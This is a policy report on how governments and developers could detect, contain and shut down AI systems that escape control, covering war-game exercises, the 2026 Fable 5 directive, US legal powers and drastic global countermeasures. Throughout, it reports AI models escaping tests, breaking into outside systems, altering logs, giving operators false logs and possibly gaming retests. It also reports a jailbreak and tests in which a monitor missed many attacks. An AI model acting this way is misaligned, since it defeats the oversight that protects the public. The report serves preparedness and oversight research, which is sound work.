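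The organisers built these futures from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. Five rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of developers make 30 combinations. The organisers selected the five mainly because they raised neglected problems, and deliberately favoured the extreme ones:

1. AI progress stalls, and today's systems spread through the economy.
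2. AI becomes much more capable but stays just short of AGI.
3. Two or more countries or companies each control a superintelligence.
4. One country or company controls the only superintelligence.
5. Nobody can control the superintelligence.

For the fifth future, the suggested response was international cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system. The workshop's recommendations go further than anything in the published results of RAND's American games. They include preventing the development of AGI or superintelligence anywhere until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

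The difference may come partly from the format. Players with two hours to respond to an attack will mostly ask for tools to fight it, while people who spend a day thinking about 2030 can ask how to avoid it. Canada also has less to lose from a halt than the United States does, because it has none of the leading AI companies. But the organisers wrote both the scenarios and the report, and they note that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of everyone who attended, so the recommendations aren't a record of what Canadian officials chose.

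### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies are also preparing for a disaster, though largely for its political consequences. Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through scenarios in which the public and politicians revolt after a catastrophe. They think the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The attack could come from rogue agents that escape an internal test or from a person misusing a model.

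The companies' planners expect Democrats in Congress to try to shut AI down quickly, but to struggle because so much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable models. The executives know that major regulation won't pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a crisis. OpenAI said that it rehearses a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

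It would be irresponsible for these companies not to prepare, and they may well have technical plans that Curi didn't describe, since she wrote about the political side. But RAND's players said repeatedly that they would need the companies' experts during an attack. If those companies are also trying to limit the blame and influence new laws, officials may have trouble telling technical advice from lobbying. An advance agreement on what the companies must hand over, and to whom, would help.

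### A story that turns on one vote

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues, is the best-known fictional treatment of such a decision. In the story, a company's researchers find signs, but no proof, that their most capable model is working against them. An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model while a Chinese rival is close behind. The story has one ending in which the committee carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone, and another in which the committee slows down and people keep control.

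The dilemma is realistic, and the story presents it more directly than Robot Insurgency does, because the committee must act on a warning before anything terrible has happened. But the story isn't evidence about what officials would choose or what would follow, since the writers decided both. They also chose an early date. Their median forecasts for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story's timeline as closer to their most likely outcome.

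### Have we seen this script before?

Lawson thinks disaster exercises repeat a script that has failed for 30 years. In this script, he says, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. He says journalists then treat serious people's participation in the exercises as evidence that the threat is real.

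He directed this at the AI companies but traces their rehearsals to RAND. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* confirms that RAND used the phrase for exercises on nuclear proliferation before applying it to cyberattacks in the 1990s. Government exercises and television dramas with names such as Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout followed.

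Lawson is right that a scenario is no evidence for its own premise. An official who expects a rogue AI because fifty people spent two hours responding to a simulated one has misunderstood the exercise. His criticism is strongest against people who make predictions. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, so anyone can check by October 2027 whether they were right.

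Girven, who works on RAND's series, had already written that its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By then the team had run nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Such exercises can be worthwhile even if the crises they simulate never happen, and Lawson accepts that some war games are serious research.

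This answers much of the criticism but not all of it. Officials have limited time, so choosing which disasters to rehearse means judging which are likely or serious enough to deserve it. Girven also calls the runs a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. The exercises have to meet a higher standard to serve as evidence of this than to be good practice.

### How far to trust the results

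The groups were small, and RAND chose the participants. It invited people whose offices dealt with AI, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and others recommended by them or by RAND's experts. Officials who think rogue AI is nonsense were probably less likely to come. Funding came partly from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on AI catastrophe, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

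Agreement among four groups is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if only half of all such groups would raise a particular need, all four would raise it about one time in 16. RAND also changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs, and the options may have influenced what the players asked for.

RAND didn't change one detail of the crisis between groups and compare their responses. For example, it didn't give some groups evidence against China and others evidence against an AI. Players said that attribution would determine their response, and their logic is convincing, but people are often poor at predicting how they would behave under different circumstances.

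The most important limitation is that the players learned for certain, in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, that AI agents had carried out the attack. Real officials might never get that confirmation, or might get it from a company that other experts contradicted. The players also knew the exercise was about AGI, so they had a reason to suspect AI that a real cabinet might not have. Because the AI had already attacked, they never had to decide whether to act on a warning that might be false.

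Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players trace the attack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure. If RAND gave these advantages to some groups at random, it could measure their effect. The think tank CNAS (2026) has asked for an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China's development of AGI. Neither proposal would test how officials handle a disputed warning. An exercise that did so would have to begin with a developer's briefing, incomplete logs and two experts who disagree. The warning would also have to be false in some runs, without the players knowing which.

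## What powers does a government have to restrict or stop a model?

The US government can get an AI model withdrawn within hours, as it did in June 2026. But it used an export law that Congress had written for other purposes, and it did not publish its evidence. American law also doesn't clearly give officials the power to make a developer stop running a model on its own computers, which they would probably want to do if they thought the developer was losing control of the model.

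### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for cyberdefence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all users.

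The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

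Outsiders couldn't judge between these accounts at the time. The government published neither the letter, which Bloomberg obtained four days later, nor the evidence behind it, and Anthropic said it had received that evidence only verbally. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim was about capability, which is the easiest kind of claim to check. Commerce could probably have tried the task on a few public models within a day. Suspending Fable 5 before testing might still have been reasonable, but such a quick test would justify a suspension of only days rather than weeks.

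Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with the company (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of what he called "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)), and the public got Fable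 5 back the next day.

Critics mostly objected to how the government had acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold for danger. The think tank CEPA notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The administration's existing dispute with Anthropic made its motives harder to judge, especially after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

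Few of these critics object to the government having such a power. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that if Commerce held every company to the standard used for Fable 5, nearly all new releases would stop.

The directive was about misuse and would have worked badly against a loss of control. It covered foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept running the models inside the company, where a model resisting its operators would have been just as dangerous. Rozenshtein adds that restricting foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

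### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

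The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. This second ground seems too narrow to justify a ban on every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

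The main legal dispute is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

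Commerce's best reply may be that a rival could train a copy of the model on enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, and the rules on release to foreigners within the United States don't cover compiled versions.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework "facially plausible". An answer that helps someone build a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, even if ordinary answers are not. This would justify blocking the dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate them from ordinary ones. The legal question therefore depends partly on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

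Both analyses treat the weights as the clearest case for export control. But the weights never leave the developer's servers when the public uses a model, so a control on them would affect few people except foreign staff and do little to stop public use. The customer's lawsuit may never resolve the matter, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed.

### A voluntary framework

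Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to take a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this framework authorises a compulsory licence.

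OpenAI's next release showed that a government can pressure a company to restrict a model even under a voluntary system. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company did not want this process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

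The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view. The Center for American Progress is liberal and often criticises Trump, but it accepts that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos. It worries more that a president could secretly favour friendly companies, or give one political party early access to a powerful model.

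The government reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The question of sharing matters a good deal to Britain, whose testers depend on American companies for access to models.

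The framework has two gaps in dealing with loss of control, both visible even in the executive order. It selects models by their cyber abilities, so it could miss one that deceived its operators but was a mediocre hacker, though a model able to escape would probably be a good hacker. It also deals with the period before release, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

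Experts had not expected government restrictions so soon. In a survey that closed two days before the directive, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2030. The median superforecaster also gave 50 percent by 2030. The action against Fable 5 did not count, because Anthropic had already released the model. GPT-5.6 is a closer case, which depends on whether a government request amounts to a restriction when the company has just seen a rival lose its two best models.

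### The other American powers

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its best-established power is to make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's. In a crisis, officials could use this to get computing power from cloud companies. They could also use the Act to demand information, as the Biden administration did when it required developers to report on their training and safety tests. These powers would help investigators but would not stop a model.

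Officials might use the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate" materials, services and facilities to stop a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government could in theory order unlicensed companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. It describes this as unlikely and more aggressive than any past use of the Act. During the pandemic, agencies mostly used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making things.

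It is also unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Hegseth threatened in February to use the Act against Anthropic, and Rozenshtein (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026) thinks an order to retrain a model would be harder to defend than an order to supply the existing model on new terms. An order to build a new off switch would presumably face the same objection. Defying an order can be a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so officials would need to confirm that it was still in force before relying on it.

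The Act may be more useful for helping companies cooperate. If the president approves, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defence that protect them from antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use such agreements to pause, or to set a common pace for larger training runs. The antitrust protection would remove one obstacle to the deliberate pacing that more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for, though each company would still have to choose to join.

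The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, passed in 1977, lets the president block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Such an order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. There is some precedent for applying the law to computing, because American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis than export controls for restricting Fable 5, partly because it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A rogue AI that an American company had built in California would also be hard to describe as a foreign threat. The law would fit better if a foreign company were running the dangerous model on rented American computers.

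Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a national emergency close radio stations or have the government take them over. To do the same to wire networks, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war. A president could invoke these powers very quickly, but a court would have to decide whether a 1934 law about radio and telephone networks covers a data centre, and whether a rogue AI can create a threat of war. A review in Lawfare dismisses both this law and the emergency economic powers as a basis for compulsory vetting of models, because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that each would need. Judges might be more lenient during an attack than about a permanent vetting system. Even so, the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly because it is reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous laws.

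None of these laws clearly allows officials to order a data centre to switch off a particular model. The closest option is probably the priority power. The government could in theory order so much computing time for itself that none was left for the model, though this would be an odd use of the power. Any order would also have to cover several companies, since Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

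In practice, officials would start by calling the developer and the data centres' owners. Most of these companies would probably cooperate if they believed the warning. If they didn't, the threat of an order might be enough, as it seems to have been with GPT-5.6. The legal uncertainty matters most when a company thinks the government is wrong and is willing to go to court.

All of this assumes that a company still controls the model. Export rules generally don't apply to software that a developer has already published. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

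### Bills before Congress

Congress is considering several bills that would replace this improvisation, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three most ambitious: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes two narrower bills, one on shutdown and one on reporting incidents.

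| Bill | Trigger | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government judges a model dangerous | It could block the model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer would need approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Continuous oversight inside AI companies | Government evaluators would work in the companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |
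| AI Kill Switch Act | An imminent or catastrophic risk | Developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Developers would have to tell Commerce within seven days |

Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act does, would have given the government a lawful way to delay Fable 5. It would do less about a model that its developer was still testing or using only for its own research, which is where several of the scientists' worst scenarios begin. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to those cases because its evaluators would already be on site. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

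The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals most directly with loss of control. It would be useful even if the government never ordered a shutdown, since a developer would have to find out in advance whether it could switch its models off. But Lieu's office describes only a duty to keep the switch and doesn't explain who could order a company to use it or on what evidence. A switch would also be little help against copies running on computers the developer doesn't control.

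Seven days is a long time to wait for a report. OpenAI's models were loose for four days, so the whole incident could have ended before a report was due. A better rule might require a short call within hours and a full report later.

Any emergency power also needs a workable definition of what triggers it. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its user had asked for 200. Such a broad definition does no harm in a bill about studying risks, but officials could abuse it if it let them shut down a company's product.

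Some states have moved faster. California's Senate Bill 53, already law, requires frontier developers to identify and report "critical safety incidents," which include loss of control. The three main federal bills would leave stronger state laws like this one in place.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to combine a temporary power to restrict models with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a congressional override. This seems a reasonable compromise. Disclosure could wait a few days if publishing a jailbreak would help criminals, but a judge could see the evidence in private from the start.

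### Britain, the European Union and China

The European Union has the clearest power over models on the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, people who expected an early restriction cited these powers, which took effect in August 2026. The powers are untested in an emergency. Recalling a model from the European market would not prevent an American company from running it in Texas, although the threat of losing European customers might persuade the company to stop.

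Britain's testers at UK AISI have no comparable power to recall a model. Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. These regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. They expire within 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. But the government didn't use the Act even in the pandemic, and it would be a drastic way to suspend one model on disputed evidence.

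Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service under rules from 2023. China's Cybersecurity Law also allows the State Council, the country's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Chinese officials would probably meet less resistance from courts and companies than American officials would. However, the 2023 rules apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company is only developing, so they have much the same gap as the American directive. The Communist Party could surely stop an internal project, but it would have to know about the problem first.

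### Preparing for an emergency

An emergency plan should set out who detects the problem, who escalates it to people who can decide, who contains the system, and who handles recovery, in that order. Suppose a developer's model has tried and failed to copy itself to an outside computer, then altered the log of the attempt. The model is still inside the company, and nobody has been hurt.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it. They also recommend standard tests and more tracking of the computing power that AI systems use. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the government place auditors inside AI companies, as it places resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor could see the altered log before the company had decided how to describe it. The SAFE AI Act would now do something similar.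 However, an auditor who spent years in a company's offices could come to share its assumptions.

The next step is to tell the right people. Somani and colleagues want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to consider compulsory reporting. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular drills, a clear division of work between agencies, and an emergency preparedness unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. In June 2026 the warning about Fable 5 reached senior officials quickly, but it came from Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world. A junior engineer with a worrying log would have had much more trouble reaching them. Escalation procedures should also help officials quickly recognize when a warning is minor.

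Containment has to be fast, but it doesn't have to mean switching everything off. Somani and colleagues recommend preparing flexible measures in advance, and warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. The playbook by Stix and colleagues concentrates on three things that people can control without knowing what a model wants:

1. **Deployment context.** What is the model for, and could its failure spread to other systems? A model that helps run a power grid needs more caution than one that drafts letters.
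2. **Affordances.** What can it reach, such as the internet, a bank account or another computer? Its operators should remove whatever the task doesn't need.
3. **Permissions.** What may it do with those things without asking? It should have the least authority that the task requires.

In the example, the developer could immediately block the model's access to the internet and the logs, then decide whether to suspend it. Officials wouldn't have to determine whether the model had a goal of its own or was only carrying out a task badly. Investigators still couldn't say for certain why Mythos 5 attacked a software project in July, but the model couldn't have done so without the internet access its testers had given it.

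The weakness of this approach is that companies pay for AI agents because the agents can do a lot without asking. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access over time, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which one fault could cause a loss of control. They also think a capable model might persuade its operators to give it more access. They think society will almost certainly face such a threat eventually, because ordinary malfunctions would continue even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't show how soon the threat would come or how bad it would be, but it is a good reason to keep emergency plans even if alignment research goes well.

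Recovery has had the least attention. Somani and colleagues group their main recommendations under detection, escalation and containment, with no separate stage for recovery. People would have to restore damaged systems from clean backups, check for surviving copies and decide whether to run the model again. The return of Fable 5 is a partial example. Anthropic added a safeguard, government testers examined it, and trusted users of Mythos 5 got access before the public got either model. Members of Congress still had to write to the Commerce Department to ask what the criteria were.

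It would be harder to decide when to restore a model that had resisted its operators. Anthropic could check its new classifier by trying the same jailbreak again. But if a model had altered its own logs, passing the next test might mean either that retraining had worked or that the model had recognised the test. Officials who had suspended such a model could have no agreed way to lift the suspension, so they should settle before a crisis what evidence would be enough and who would judge it.

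## What could a state do if an AI had spread beyond its developer?

A state could probably stop a rogue AI that was running on a few known computers by disconnecting them or switching them off. If copies were running all over the world, no government could reliably remove them, and the most drastic measures might hurt people more than they hurt the AI. Officials would therefore be most likely to succeed early on, when their evidence was weakest.

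### Stopping an AI at one site

The incidents of 2026 needed only local measures. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI has since changed its emergency procedure. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its own monitor by running 40 specially designed attacks past it ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight all ten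 times.

If the developer misses the problem or can't fix it, others have to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), sets out six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Step | Who would act | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | The developer or the business using it | Nobody is watching closely enough |
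| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach them |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Many private companies | One may be missed, and the legal powers are untested |
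| Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power in a middling emergency, where a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware they can find. In a worse emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the firm false logs. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted version.

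A government would find it hard to cut power quickly to the data centres running the AI. In the United States, Colgan and colleagues conclude, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could order a shutdown, but perhaps not soon enough. Even a lawful power cut might achieve little, since backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

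If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order to the data centre's operator. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) partly fills this gap by proposing a law that would require operators to shut down their on-site systems when they receive a lawful order, and to be equipped to do so. An independent body would authorise the order quickly, courts and Congress would review it afterwards, and it would expire automatically. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, so it could at least draft such a law.

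Wasinger and Yang also want chips that officials can disable remotely. CNAS proposed similar chips in 2024, which would run only with a valid licence. But Axios notes that existing versions would need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to agree to build the mechanism into all advanced chips.

Any off switch creates a risk of its own, because a hostile state that gained control of it could disable a model that hospitals and businesses relied on. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) criticizes the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, though its title overstates the case. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). A British switch would have had limited reach, because the leading American models can run in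 other countries.

### When local measures stop being enough

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides containment into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects one data centre at most.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down parts of the internet or whole groups of data centres.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity across wide areas, and could endanger billions of people.

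Its author, Ross Gruetzemacher, expects a sudden jump between the first two classes. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so officials may not be able to expand their response gradually. He also describes a short period when a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. Local measures could still work then, but the period might end before a court issues an order.

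As a rough guide, Gruetzemacher suggests using each class only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. This resembles the threshold rule but leaves out how likely the measure is to work. He would use Class 2 only if humans were about to lose control of the world and officials had very strong verification, which he admits they may not get in time.

### Vermeer's three global options

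Smith and colleagues reported that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a way to attack a rogue AI that had already spread. A month later, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who helped write that report, examined three possibilities in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that officials have already established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

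The paper is a preliminary review of published research, with no experiments, and its assumptions leave out much of the difficulty. Officials would first have to establish that the threat was real, and none of the three options would be defensible if the warning were doubtful.

### Nuclear explosions in space

A state could try to destroy the computers and power supplies that the AI needed by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground. In 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*.

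Vermeer thinks this could work only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would do enough damage to the right equipment.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate.

How much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would disable is very uncertain, and nobody can find out without causing one. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength about tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better protected buildings, while the electrical grid could be badly damaged.

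A pulse attack would also take many warheads. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. At that rate, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500, close to the New START treaty's limit on deployed US warheads. Attacking only known data centres would take far fewer, but if officials knew where the AI was, they could cut the power there instead.

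The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to disable other countries' infrastructure, and Vermeer warns that this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. American leaders could explain their plan first, but other governments would have to accept, within hours, an extraordinary claim about an AI from a country preparing to fire.

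Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold and concludes that the option may not be viable. If anything, this seems too optimistic, because the attack could leave people without power, communications or computers while some of the AI survived.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading further and to keep its copies from working together. People would still have to remove the AI from every infected computer, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

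Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. It has no central switch, and traffic can travel through more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks interfering with the systems that direct traffic might be feasible for a while. He judges it impossible to physically disconnect all the equipment in any useful amount of time, because thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to take part.

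The plan also depends on other countries. Most of the largest network companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington would need their help or have to coerce them all at once. Even the version that Vermeer considers more manageable involves operators in three allied countries. The plan also assumes that the AI depends on the same systems people do, which Vermeer doubts.

The shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control, industrial systems and the armed forces. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely damage supply chains. But he adds that a partial shutdown could still be useful. By slowing the AI's spread, it might give people time to protect the most important systems. One country could also partly isolate its own networks without anyone else's agreement, which makes a regional shutdown much more plausible than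 a global one, though still very harmful.

### Sending an AI after the AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs, of which he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. Either would do much less damage to infrastructure than the other two options.

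Both kinds of program would have to be good at breaking into computers and able to compete with an opponent that adapts. The hunter/killer would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer fears that these requirements conflict, since a program with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that had none, while one without limits could itself escape. The government's one advantage would be that it could give its program entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

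Nobody has publicly shown that a hunter/killer program works. The break-ins of 2026 showed that the hacking ability it would need is much less speculative than when Vermeer wrote, but control over AI has not improved to match. Even a direct prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5 in UK AISI's replays, and a hunter/killer would be working on millions of other people's computers.

Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative. Vox compares it to the cane toads that Australians introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles but killed many other animals. Nate Soares, who prominently argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, told Vox that he was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to keep AI in check. Gruetzemacher would save such programs for removing an AI that people had already contained. That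 seems a better use, because people would have more time to test the programs and be under less pressure to remove the limits on them.

Vermeer suggests using the three options in layers, with nuclear explosions as a last resort. But the options could interfere with one another. Disconnecting networks could cut the hunter/killer off from its targets, and an electromagnetic pulse might destroy the data centres it ran on.

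### Could people deter an AI, or bargain with it?

Vermeer deliberately leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade a rogue AI, although he says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Deterrence would mean convincing the AI that trying to take control would fail or leave it worse off. Bargaining would mean offering it something in return for stopping.

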